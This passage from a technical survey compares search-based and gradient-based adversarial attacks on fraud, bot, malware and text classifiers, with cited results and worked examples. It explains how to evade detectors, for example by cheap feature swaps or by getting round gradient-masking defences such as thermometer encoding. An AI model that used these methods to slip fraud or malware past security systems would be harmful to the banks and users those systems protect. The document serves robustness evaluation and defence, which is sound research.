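The greedy rule can make this mistake on payments just above the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a payment a 50.1% probability of fraud. A new device costs $0.10 and would reduce this to 49.9%, which is enough to get through, at a rate of 2 percentage points per dollar. A new card costs $20 and would reduce it to 5.1%, a rate of 2.25 points per dollar. Universal Greedy chooses the card because its rate is higher. The researchers do not analyse their outliers, so this is only one possible cause. If it is the main cause, the search could avoid most of the outliers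 by returning the cheapest neighbour that gets through.

For a defender, the average is a poor summary of these results. A bank can rely on the median to estimate what a typical fraudster would pay, but if it used hill climbing to find payments that a fraudster could disguise for a few cents, it would miss the outliers.

### Does a better ranking or a wider beam help?

The table gives the success rates from Kireev and colleagues' comparison of ranking rules, as percentages averaged over the three models. In the "break-even" columns, the attacker could spend as much on each record as they stood to gain from it.

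| Ranking rule | Fraud, $10 | Fraud, $30 | Fraud, break-even | Bots, $1,000 | Bots, $10,000 | Bots, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.3 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 21.6 |
| Cost plus confidence | 42.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 20.3 |
| Potential Search | 45.3 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 21.5 |
| Basic Greedy | 42.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 85.0 | 21.6 |

The rules differ by at most three percentage points in every column. The second rule is called A*, but it has none of A*'s guarantees because it keeps only one record and uses the model's confidence as its estimate, which may be higher than the real remaining cost. The table also measures only whether an attack stayed within its budget, so an attack that costs $9 counts as a success even if $0.10 would have been enough.

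Keeping 10 or 100 records in the queue instead of one made almost no difference. On the fraud data, all three queue sizes succeeded for 45.3% of payments with a $10 budget and for 56% to 57% with a $30 budget, and the bot data gave equivalent results. A queue of one was the fastest.

In the one exception, with no budget limit, a queue of one succeeded for 68% of payments and the wider queues for 56% to 57%. The three changes together cost $20.30, so a limit of $30 should make no difference if the attacker pays for each feature only once, and the wider queues did have the same success rates with and without the limit. The jump to 68% therefore looks more like a quirk of the experiment than an advantage of narrow search, and the researchers do not explain it.

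A wider queue, or beam, has little chance to help here because the attacker needs to change at most three features. A beam is useful when an early choice causes trouble several moves later.

### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Uniform-cost search becomes impractical when an ensemble has hundreds of features with many cutoffs each. Kantchelian and colleagues instead describe the problem as an *integer program*, a list of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers, with a linear cost to minimise. Their program has a yes/no variable for each cutoff, which records on which side of it the changed record falls, and a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the record ends there. The constraints are:

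- A record below one cutoff for a feature is also below every higher cutoff for that feature.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and the record must pass every test on the way to it.
- Each one-hot feature has a one in exactly one position.
- The values of the active leaves add up to 0 or less, so that the record gets through.

The program minimizes a weighted sum of the cutoff variables, and each feature can have its own weight. A general-purpose solver splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot improve on the best answer so far.

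*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared a greedy search with this exact method. The search starts from an input that already gets through and moves it towards the original. At each step it considers every change that moves the input to a different leaf in one tree, and chooses the one that brings the input closest to the original and still gets through. It repeats this from 20 random starting points and keeps the best result. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters also worked backwards, from a legitimate message.

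The next table gives some of the results for ordinary boosted trees. Distance is the largest change in any one feature, and times are per input.

| Data | Greedy distance relative to the minimum | Greedy time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions | 1.00 | 0.04 seconds | 52 minutes |
| Diabetes | 1.05 | 0.002 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Forest types | 1.14 | 0.04 seconds | 10 minutes |
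| Web spam | 1.25 | 0.05 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 2.07 | 0.24 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Images of clothing | 2.15 | 0.37 seconds | 15 minutes |

Over all nine datasets, the median ratio of the greedy distance to the minimum was 1.14, and the two image datasets had the worst results. On ensembles trained to resist attacks, the greedy distance was between 1.01 and 1.43 times the minimum. These ratios compare average distances, so a few large misses like those in the fraud data could go unnoticed.

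Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of their search that changes one feature at a time, as hill climbing does. It often got stuck, because reaching a new leaf may require several features to change together. On the digits, its average straight-line distance from the original was 0.229, compared with 0.108 when a move could change several features. The exact minimum was 0.043, so one-feature moves led to examples roughly five times as far away as necessary. On the particle data, where the greedy search did best, the distances for the two kinds of move differed by only about a fifth.

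These experiments used numeric inputs rather than categorical ones, and a search that starts from a successful input cannot fail the way hill climbing from the original input can. They are still a reason for caution about the fraud and bot results above, where few features could change or the model was linear.

### Text, where nobody knows the minimum

A long text has too many possible rewordings for an exact search, so the best available comparison is with a stronger search. Yoo and colleagues gave every search the same synonyms and rules about which replacements preserve meaning. Beam search with a width of eight succeeded more often than hill climbing in all 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and synonym source they tested, but only by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. On the Yelp reviews, it needed five to seven times as many queries as hill climbing.

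The strongest alternative was *particle swarm optimisation*, which keeps a population of texts and combines each with the best ones found so far. On Yelp reviews with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, it fooled the BERT classifier on 74.9% of reviews, compared with 63.2% for hill climbing and 67.3% for beam search with a width of eight. At least 11.7% of the reviews therefore had an adversarial version that hill climbing did not find.

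A search that succeeds more often does not necessarily make smaller changes. Yoo and colleagues also counted the words each search replaced for the same reviews and classifier, using only texts for which every search had succeeded.

| Search | Words replaced |
|---|---|
| Beam of eight | 4.46% |
| Hill climbing | 4.76% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.70% |
| Particle swarm | 9.67% |

Hill climbing replaced about 7% more words than beam search, so it exceeded the true minimum by at least that much on average. Particle swarm search replaced more than twice as many words as either. Texts on which every search succeeds are probably easier, so hill climbing may exceed the minimum by more on the rest.

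Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on classifiers like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement tends to add less when others have already been made. That would explain why hill climbing, which never reconsiders its choices, does nearly as well as beam search. But beam search with a width of eight makes most of the same choices as hill climbing, so the small difference between their results is weak evidence that either is close to the minimum.

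### Upper and lower bounds

Any adversarial example that a search finds gives an *upper bound* on the minimum cost. If hill climbing finds one that costs $14, the true minimum is at most $14 and may be far lower. On the boosted trees that recognise digits, Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks besides their own, which found distances of about 4, 8, 14 and 70 times the exact minimum. A defender who used only the weakest attack would have overestimated the model's robustness by a factor of about 70.

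A failed greedy search does not prove that the minimum cost is above the budget, except in special cases such as an additive score with equal costs. In the fraud experiment, with a $10 budget, two of the ranking rules got 42.4% of payments through and the other two got 45.3% through. Each of the first two rules therefore missed a change that was within budget for at least about 3% of payments. The success rate of an attack is thus a lower bound on the share of records that an attacker could get past the classifier.

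To show that a classifier is robust, a defender needs a *lower bound* on the minimum cost. An exact search can provide one even if the defender stops it early. If uniform-cost search has examined every record below $10 without success, the minimum is at least $10. With A*, the bound is the lowest total of cost and estimate left in the queue. On the small detector, this total reaches $10.33 after A* has examined two records. All the prices are whole dollars, so the minimum is at least $11. Together with hill climbing's $14 answer, this places the minimum between $11 and $14 after only a few queries. Weighted A* also gives a lower bound, because its answer costs at most ε times the minimum, so the minimum is at least that cost divided by ε.

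Comparing two classifiers by their upper bounds can be misleading, because the one that looks more robust may only be harder to search. Kantchelian and colleagues had this problem with the ensemble they trained on adversarial examples. The solver could not finish, so they reported the best solution it found within an hour, starting from a greedy solution. Measured by the number of pixels changed, this ensemble looked more robust than a support vector machine, which had previously ranked first. But the support vector machine's figures also came from a greedy search, so the true order could be the reverse.

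Their finding that the same training made the ensemble weaker against other kinds of change is much more secure. When they measured the size of the changes instead of counting pixels, the upper bounds for the new ensemble were well below the exact minimums for the original one, and the new ensemble's true minimums can't be higher than those bounds.

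## What a gradient can and cannot say about a category

The searches described so far score real records and compare the results. An attacker with white-box access to a neural network can also compute the *gradient* of the score, a list of the rates at which the score changes as the value at each input position increases. One calculation gives the rates for all positions, however many there are. Attackers have used the gradient on categorical inputs to guide a search through points between real inputs, to predict the effect of each swap, and to search the space of numbers that the network has learned to represent its categories.

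### Following the slope

The standard gradient attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. To lower a score, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input, and move every position by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the score.
2. If any position is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. This step is the *projection*.
3. Repeat until the score stops falling.

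As a formula,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇s(xₜ))),

where ∇s is the gradient and Π is the projection. The inputs within the limit form the "ball" around the original. For images with brightness between 0 and 1, a common limit is 8/256, or about 0.031, which is too small for people to notice.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). They ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the classifier's loss was about equally high at all of them. The researchers acknowledged that these restarts could not rule out a few points with much higher loss that gradients rarely lead to.

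This evidence is about images, where an attacker can use almost any point in the ball. With categorical inputs, almost none of those points can come from a real record.

### A card that is 60% Visa

Suppose a payment detector encodes Visa as (1, 0) and Mastercard as (0, 1). With the rest of the payment fixed, its score is

s = 0.3v − 0.7m,

where v and m are the two positions. The detector flags the payment with a Visa card, at 0.3, and would accept it with a Mastercard, at −0.7. PGD treats v and m as ordinary numbers. The table shows its progress with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

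| Step | Visa | Mastercard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| 3, before projection | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| 3, after projection | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.10 |

The result gets past the detector, but no card is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Rounding to the nearest real card restores the original Visa payment, which the detector flags. The gradient pointed towards Mastercard, but the rounding lost that information. Hill climbing would have tried Mastercard and succeeded on its first move.

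Attacks of this kind *relax* the problem by allowing values between the valid ones and rounding at the end. If the limit on the change to each position is below 0.5, rounding to the largest value always restores the original category, because the original position stays above 0.5 and all the others stay below it. A limit of 1 allows any change of category.

A limit on the total L1 distance avoids this problem, but rounding can still undo the change. In the small bot detector, if the positions for each feature can take any non-negative values that add up to 1, the smallest relaxed change that brings the score to 0 has a distance of 2.14. It switches the app fully to mobile and moves about 7% of the weight for account age from bucket 1 to bucket 4. Rounding returns the age to bucket 1, which leaves the score at 0.1, so the account is still flagged. The smallest real change that avoids the flag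 has a distance of 4.

In both examples, the relaxed answer at least points towards a real one. With a non-linear classifier, there may be no real answer in that direction. If the score is 0.5 − 4vm, the detector flags both Visa and Mastercard payments with a score of 0.5, but a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard scores −0.5. The training data contains no such cards, so the network has not learned a sensible score for them. PGD can therefore find an input that evades the detector but matches no possible payment.

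Instead of rounding, an attacker can treat the relaxed row as probabilities and sample cards from it. With a 40% chance of Mastercard, ten draws include at least one Mastercard 99.4% of the time. Sampling is needlessly indirect for choosing between two cards, but it makes more sense when dozens of features can change together. PCAA, a 2022 attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe in their review, treats changes to categories as probability distributions and estimates the average gradient over them. Nandy and colleagues (2023) also relax the one-hot row, but they minimise a combination of terms, including the number of edits and an entropy term that can push each feature towards a single value.

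### How many gradient attacks began with images

In 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 19 gradient attacks on tabular data and found that 13 of them adapted methods designed for images. Four start from PGD, two from a close relative of it, five from methods that look for the smallest change that flips the decision, and two from saliency maps, which rank the positions by their gradients. The adaptations mostly add penalties for unwanted changes or a step that repairs records that break the rules of their domain. LowProFool (2019), for example, penalises changes to the features most closely correlated with the outcome.

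Of the six attacks that do not directly adapt an image method, only PCAA and the attack by Nandy and colleagues are built around categories. The others mainly deal with relationships between features, such as sensor readings that must change together. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that small changes to image attacks may be enough in many situations, although categories often need a specialised approach. Their count supports the claim about categories better than the claim about small changes, because it records which methods researchers started from and does not measure how close the resulting attacks come to the minimum cost.

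### What relaxation does to measured robustness

Relaxation can also make a classifier seem less robust than it is. In the Twitter experiment, Kulynych and colleagues found that the real minimum cost was up to 26 times the continuous distance, or up to 486 times when the attacker wanted 75% confidence.

Both figures are maximums over 41 accounts. The continuous distance averaged 2.18, while the average account needed 2.2 moves, each counted as a distance of 2, for a total of 4.4. The typical gap was therefore closer to a factor of two. Very large ratios can arise for accounts just above the threshold, because their scores need only a small change but the smallest real move is still a distance of 2. For example, an account that needed one move and had a continuous distance of 0.077 would have a ratio of 26.

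The ratio of 486 is harder to explain. To reach 75% confidence, every flagged account has to lose at least 1.1 points, so none can start very close to the goal. Kulynych and colleagues' example accounts have scores between about 2 and 5.6. These scores and the average distance suggest that the model's largest weight was no more than about 2.6. The continuous distance to 75% confidence would then be at least 0.4, and a ratio of 486 would require about 100 moves. That does not fit an average of 3.9 moves with a standard deviation of 2.7. The two distances in the ratio may refer to different thresholds, and 26 is the safer figure to use.

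The continuous distance makes a classifier look weaker than it is, but it is a valid lower bound on the real cost. Every real record is also a point in the continuous space, so the closest adversarial example in that space is at least as close as the closest real one. As in the proof for A*, the cost of a path is at least the straight-line distance between its ends if each move costs at least the distance it covers. Unlike that proof, this argument applies to any type of classifier.

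The bound can be rounded up to the next even number, because real one-hot changes have distances of 2, 4, 6 and so on. In the small detector, a continuous distance of 1.3 shows that the attacker needs a distance of at least 2. If the values in each feature's one-hot positions must be non-negative and add up to 1, the bound rises to 2.14. This proves that the attacker needs a distance of at least 4, which is the actual minimum.

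The guarantee applies only to the true continuous minimum. A simple formula gives this minimum for a linear classifier. For a neural network, PGD finds a point that evades the classifier but may miss a closer one. The distance to the point it finds is an upper bound on the continuous minimum, so it does not bound the real cost from above or below. Formal methods can compute the continuous minimum or a lower bound on it, but Kulynych and colleagues note that these methods take much more computation than the formula for linear models.

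### Gradients as forecasts

An attacker can avoid fractional cards altogether by using the gradient only to predict what each real swap would do. Replacing category a with category b lowers position a from 1 to 0 and raises position b from 0 to 1. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the score would change by

∂s/∂x_b − ∂s/∂x_a,

which is the gradient at the new category minus the gradient at the old one. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this forecast to change letters in news articles so that a neural network assigned them to the wrong topic. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-letter swaps. Scoring them all takes 13,800 queries, but one run of the network and one gradient calculation rank the whole list.

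This is hill climbing with a way to rank the neighbours that takes less computation, and the attacker can recompute the gradient after each change. For a linear classifier the forecast is exact, because the gradient is the points table. In the small detector, the forecast for switching from automation software to mobile is −0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5, which matches the actual drop. The reduction in computation is modest when a record has few neighbours, as in the Twitter detector, where a record has 28.

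Papernot and colleagues used saliency maps to choose which pixels to brighten or darken. Grosse and colleagues adapted the method to malware detectors with yes/no features. If one position represents such a feature, the predicted effect of switching it on is the gradient at that position. The attack repeatedly adds the feature with the most favourable predicted effect.

HotFlip also covers insertions and deletions. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a series of swaps and add up the predicted changes in loss. They then divide the sum by a factor that grows with the number of swaps, because otherwise an edit that shifts many letters would score higher just because it involves more swaps.

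In the main test, the attack used beam search, keeping ten candidates at a time, and could change up to 10% of the characters. On average, it needed to change 4.2% to flip the decision. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P made the network classify one world news article as science and technology with 95% confidence. The attack could make the network at least 90% confident in the wrong topic for more than 90% of the articles. Keeping a single candidate worked less well, especially when the attack had to reach high confidence.

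### When the forecast ranks the wrong swap first

The forecast assumes that the slope at the current record continues all the way to the new category. Suppose a small network scores a Visa payment as

s = 0.6 + max(0, 0.4 − 3m) − 1.5a,

where m is the position for Mastercard and a the one for American Express. The middle term is a *ReLU*, a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start, m and a are both 0 and the score is 1.0.

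| Card | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Visa (current) | – | 1.0 |
| Mastercard | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| American Express | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The slope for Mastercard is −3, twice as steep as the slope for American Express, so an attack that relies on the forecast switches to Mastercard. But the ReLU reaches zero when m is about 0.13, and the score stops falling there. The switch lowers the score by 0.4 instead of the predicted 3, so the detector still flags the payment, which it would not have done if the attack had switched to American Express.

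The forecast can also miss a useful swap. If a ReLU is at zero for the current record, its slope is zero too, so the forecast leaves out any effect the swap would have by turning the ReLU on. An attack that relies only on forecasts may therefore never try the best change.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the poor results of attacks that rely only on gradients to the kinks in ReLUs and the distance between a word and its replacement. A gradient describes the network's behavior only near the current input, and even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart.

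The attack uses gradients to choose which words to change and the classifier's actual scores to choose their replacements. In each round, it picks the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of their permitted replacements, and keeps the version with the best score. The table compares this attack with two other methods on a convolutional text classifier, with each method allowed to replace up to 20% of the words.

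| Texts | Gradient only | Real scores only | Gradient, then real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Email | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient-only attack was about seven times as fast as hill climbing with real scores, but it succeeded far less often. The combined attack succeeded most often and took roughly a quarter as long as hill climbing.

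The combined attack's advantage over hill climbing may be partly due to an unusual feature of the classifier, which randomly switched off 5% of its units each time it ran, so the same text could receive slightly different scores. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement, while the effect of changing five words at once is large enough to detect. Trying words in combination also helps when they interact. On a classifier without this randomness, hill climbing might come closer to matching the combined attack.

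The experiment supports using forecasts to make a shortlist. If an attacker scores only the 20 most promising of 13,800 swaps, the search can recover from many forecasting errors and still use a tiny fraction of the queries needed to score them all. The shortlist fails only when the best swaps are forecast too poorly to be included.

### Attacks in a learned space

Neural networks often convert each category into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned during training. Categories that affect the output in similar ways tend to have nearby embeddings. An attacker can run PGD on these numbers and then pick the category whose embedding is nearest the result.

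Representing categories as numbers gives them distances, but the attacker still has to end at a real category. Suppose a network assigns 0 to Visa, 1 to Mastercard and 3 to American Express. If an attack starts at Visa and stops at 0.4, the nearest card is still Visa. If it moves towards American Express but stops at 1.8, the nearest card is Mastercard, which the detector may well flag. Mapping back to a real value is probably easier for text than for a feature with four card types, because text has tens of thousands of words and one is more likely to be close to any given point.

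The attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review differ in how they get from a changed embedding back to real categories. Mathov and colleagues (2020) embed the entire record, including its numeric features, use a saliency map to change the embedding, and then project the result onto permitted values. Duan and colleagues (2024) take the new categories from similar records in the other class, so every category they use occurs in real data. Wang and colleagues' OMPGS attack (2020) uses the embedding only to find the feature with the largest gradient, then searches over that feature's real values, so it never has to map a point back.

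Defenders training a network to resist attacks face a similar choice. They can add noise to the embeddings, which is fast, or train on real changed inputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two on their news classifier. Their attack succeeded on 98% of articles when the network had no training against attacks, 87% after it was trained with noise chosen to mislead it, and 69% after it was trained on real letter swaps. Training on real swaps also reduced the error rate on unchanged articles from 8.3% to 7.7%.

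The test favoured training on real swaps, because the attack also used swaps. Even so, the noise consisted of points between letters, which no attacker can type, and training on it prepared the network poorly for the changes an attacker can make.

### Why buckets hide the gradient

Because the score is flat within each bucket, PGD on the raw number of replies never changes that number. In the small detector, it would miss the 0.9-point drop in the starting account's score from crossing into reply bucket 2.

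An evaluator who ran only PGD on the raw numbers would conclude that the detector was impossible to evade, but hill climbing over the buckets would find the $13 or $16 answer within a few queries. Bucketing prevents changes within a bucket from affecting the detector, but an attacker who knows the bucket edges needs only changes that cross them.

A white-box attacker can also avoid the problem by taking the gradient with respect to the encoded row instead of the raw number. For the small detector, that gradient is again the points table. This does not work on decision trees, because their output is a step function of the encoded row too.

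Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect *gradient shattering*. A step inside the model makes the gradient missing or wrong, so attacks that need it fail even when adversarial examples are close by. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless, by shattering or other means. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

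### Thermometer encoding

One of the seven, proposed by Buckman, Roy and colleagues in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones that fills with ones from one end, like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. Unlike one-hot encoding, this keeps the order of the levels, because the rows for closer values match in more positions. The designers wanted the network to respond less linearly to its input, since one theory held that excessive linearity caused adversarial examples.

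"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported that its method raised accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50% to 79% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Ordinary PGD cannot work through the encoding, so the researchers built a gradient attack for encoded inputs and used it both to test the network and to produce adversarial examples for its training.

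In their results, adversarial examples made for a different network, without thermometer encoding, reduced the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access to the defended network, only reduced it to about 80%. Full access should never make an attacker less successful, so the white-box attack must have been missing many adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues found them with a technique they call *backward pass differentiable approximation*. It computes the network's output with the real encoding, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces each sudden jump in the encoding with a ramp that rises gradually once the brightness passes the threshold. The resulting slope isn't exact, but it usually has the right sign, because a brighter pixel fills more positions. The attack was many times less effective when they also used the ramp to compute the output.

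The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly, with a limit of 0.031 on the change to each pixel.

| Network | Designers' attack | Approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection. Training on adversarial examples without the encoding left an accuracy of about 47%, and adding the encoding lowered it. Athalye and colleagues think this happened because the attack used in training was weak and the network learned to resist only that attack. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another way around the encoding, which is to train substitute networks that have usable gradients and craft the adversarial examples on those.

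The ramp carries over easily to bucketed features. An attacker can draw a straight line through the points for successive reply buckets, follow its slope, and use the real detector to check when the score falls. Categories such as card type have no underlying numerical order, so the attacker has to go back to relaxed rows, forecasts or embeddings for them.

### Signs that a gradient attack has failed

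Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a classifier is obscuring its gradients rather than resisting attacks. One is that an attack without gradient access does better than one with it. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Hill climbing needs only the classifier's score, so it is a strong check of this kind that takes little compute. If it gets a record past the classifier within the same limits as a failed PGD attack, the PGD failure is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

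Another sign is a success rate that does not rise as the attacker's limit grows. However, rounding can also cause this in relaxed attacks on categories. When the attack rounds each feature to its largest position, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.4 cannot change any category, so the success rate stays flat.

They also expect an attack with no limit to succeed every time, and treat anything less as evidence of a poor attack. This is reasonable for images, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture, but not when some features are beyond the attacker's control. In the Twitter experiment with real prices, for example, 30% of flagged accounts could not get past the classifier at any price, so a gradient attack could not have succeeded on more than 70% of them.

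## Hill climbing and gradient attacks compared in experiments

Few researchers have run hill climbing and gradient attacks on the same classifier, and their results conflict. Hill climbing did better on a payment detector with three changeable features, but a gradient attack found far more adversarial examples in much less time on networks with dozens of numeric inputs. The limit on the attacker's changes explains much of the difference.

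### Greedy search against PGD on payment fraud

In 2023 Kireev and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on TabNet, which they had trained to detect fraud in a dataset of about 600,000 card payments. The attacker could change the device type, the email domain and the card type. Universal Greedy, the version of hill climbing that looks for the largest drop in the score per dollar, used only the model's score. PGD followed the model's gradient for 100 or 1,000 steps. Universal Greedy fooled the model more often at every budget, and its adversarial examples cost less. The result was the same on the Twitter bot data. The comparison did not include run time.

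No existing attack used dollar prices, so the researchers adapted PGD. Their version limits the total price of the changes, charges partial category changes proportionally, and converts the result back to real categories. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot be fully like for like.

The task also suits hill climbing because only three features can change, so the search needs at most three useful moves and can score every option at each one. PGD has to work with partial changes, which an attacker can't buy. For example, a new card type costs $20, so with a $10 budget PGD can spend everything on going halfway to one. Hill climbing rules out the card because it exceeds the budget, and tries the much cheaper device or email domain. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 100 does not remove the problem of partial changes.

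### Thousands of yes/no features

Scoring every neighbour becomes impractical when a record has thousands of them. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 competition whose detectors read 22,761 yes/no features, one for each Windows function a program might call. Attackers could add functions but not remove any. Reaching a local minimum sometimes takes hundreds of changes, and plain hill climbing would need about 4.5 million queries to make 200 changes to a single program.

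The winning attack, GRAMS, uses the gradient to choose the changes and the detector's real output to check them:

1. Compute the gradient for the current program, and select the k permitted changes with the largest gradients. At the start, k is 8.
2. Make all k changes at once and run the detector on the result.
3. If the result looks more innocent, keep it and double k. Otherwise, discard it and halve k.
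4. Stop when even the single most promising change does not help.

One variant makes random jumps when it gets stuck and then searches again. Another restarts ten times from feature combinations that resemble harmless programs. Before the competition, Verwer and colleagues compared all three with a standard gradient attack that moves through fractional values and then rounds them at random. They tested the methods on networks that they had trained to resist various attacks. The table gives the percentage of malware that each network missed.

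| Attack used in training | Unmodified malware | Gradient and rounding | GRAMS | GRAMS with jumps | GRAMS with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and rounding | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Gradient with yes/no steps | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| GRAMS | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 |
| GRAMS with jumps | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| GRAMS with restarts | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

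In the first row, GRAMS got up to 64% of the malware past the network, while the rounding attack raised the share of missed malware by less than one percentage point. The rounding attack alone therefore made the network look misleadingly robust. Both attacks had the same gradients, but GRAMS did better because it tested every step on a real set of features and kept only the steps that worked.

The choice of attack hardly mattered on an undefended network. The organisers' gradient attacks, which had full access to the model, got more than 99% of the malware past it.

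In the competition itself, attackers did not know which detectors they would face. GRAMS got 44% of its malware past a network trained against the rounding attack, but at most 5% past the three strongest entries. Those three missed between 5% and 11% of unmodified malware, so the attack had made the programs easier to detect. Two of them were networks with no negative weights, in which an added function can never lower the score. If attackers can only add features, no attack can succeed against such a network, including hill climbing. However, these networks were somewhat less accurate on unmodified files. The better of the two had an F1 score of 0.883, compared with 0.913 for the undefended network, where F1 combines missed malware and false alarms.

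### CAPGD, MOEVA and their combination

The malware challenge set no limit on the number of added functions. Most later tests allow only small changes and require the changed record to obey rules. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the web address containing it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared three attacks under such conditions.

*CAPGD* is a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for broken rules from its objective. After each step, it recalculates any feature that the rules define in terms of others. It halves its step size when progress stalls. It runs for ten steps from the original record and another ten from a random point nearby.

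*MOEVA* is a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's output. It searches for records that fool the classifier, stay close to the original and obey the rules. It runs for 100 generations with 100 new records in each, which takes about 10,000 queries per original record.

The third attack is the graph search developed by Kulynych and Kireev's groups, which the paper calls BF*. It divided each numeric feature into 150 bins and ran for at most 100 iterations. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records for which CAPGD found no adversarial example.

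The researchers ran all of these on five neural networks for each of four datasets, with a limit of 0.5 on the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). They attacked only the records that matter most, such as phishing sites and botnet traffic. The table shows the percentage of these records that the networks still classified correctly and the run time in seconds, both averaged over the five networks. A lower percentage means a stronger attack.

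| Data | Features / rules | No attack | CAPGD | Graph search | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 63 / 14 | 93% | 34% (3 s) | 93% (119 s) | 35% (95 s) | 28% (44 s) |
| Loans | 28 / 9 | 68% | 18% (3 s) | 51% (279 s) | 18% (70 s) | 13% (37 s) |
| Botnet traffic | 756 / 360 | 96% | 96% (6 s) | 79% (534 s) | 65% (113 s) | 65% (128 s) |
| Intensive care | 186 / 31 | 77% | 47% (3 s) | 73% (3,345 s) | 54% (61 s) | 45% (45 s) |

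CAPGD did about as well as MOEVA on the phishing and loan datasets, and better on intensive care, in a small fraction of the time. On botnet traffic, CAPGD found no adversarial examples, while MOEVA, which doesn't use gradients, found some. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a sign of unusable gradients, so CAPGD's failure there is only weak evidence that the networks were robust.

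The combination works because the two attacks miss different records. Across all the experiments, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, only MOEVA on 953, and only the graph search on 5. CAA also saves time because it runs MOEVA, the slower attack, only on the records where CAPGD fails. On one loan network, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 50. When CAPGD finds no adversarial examples, as on the botnet data, running it first adds a few seconds for no benefit.

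CPGD, the same group's earlier gradient attack, barely worked. Against one phishing network, it left 91.9% of sites correctly classified, while CAPGD left 10.9%. Comparing CPGD with a search would have suggested that gradients were of little use on such data. The PGD that Kireev and colleagues used in the fraud experiment lacked most of CAPGD's improvements, so their comparison doesn't show how a stronger gradient attack would have done.

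### Why the graph search did so badly

The graph search had three disadvantages here, none of them inherent in the method. First, the version that Simonetto and colleagues tested ignored relationships between features, and they counted every record that broke a rule as a failure. Kulynych's transformation graph can exclude such records.

Second, switching a one-hot category produces an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. A limit of 0.5 rules out every category change unless the evaluator scales the encoded values down, so the experiments compared the attacks almost entirely on changes to numeric features.

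Third, an L2 limit favors attacks that change many features slightly. Suppose a score depends equally on 63 numeric features, and lowering any of them by 1 lowers the score by 1. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, lowering one feature by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5, while lowering all 63 by 0.063 lowers it by about 4. A gradient attack makes all 63 changes in one step. Hill climbing that selects the largest drop uses the whole limit on one feature and can make no further changes. This may explain the results on the phishing data, where the graph search finished sooner than MOEVA on four of the five networks and found almost no adversarial examples.

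A budget in dollars or moves gives no such advantage to spreading changes out. If an attacker alters 63 features, all 63 changes count against the budget, so it is usually better to make only the few most effective changes, which are the ones hill climbing looks for.

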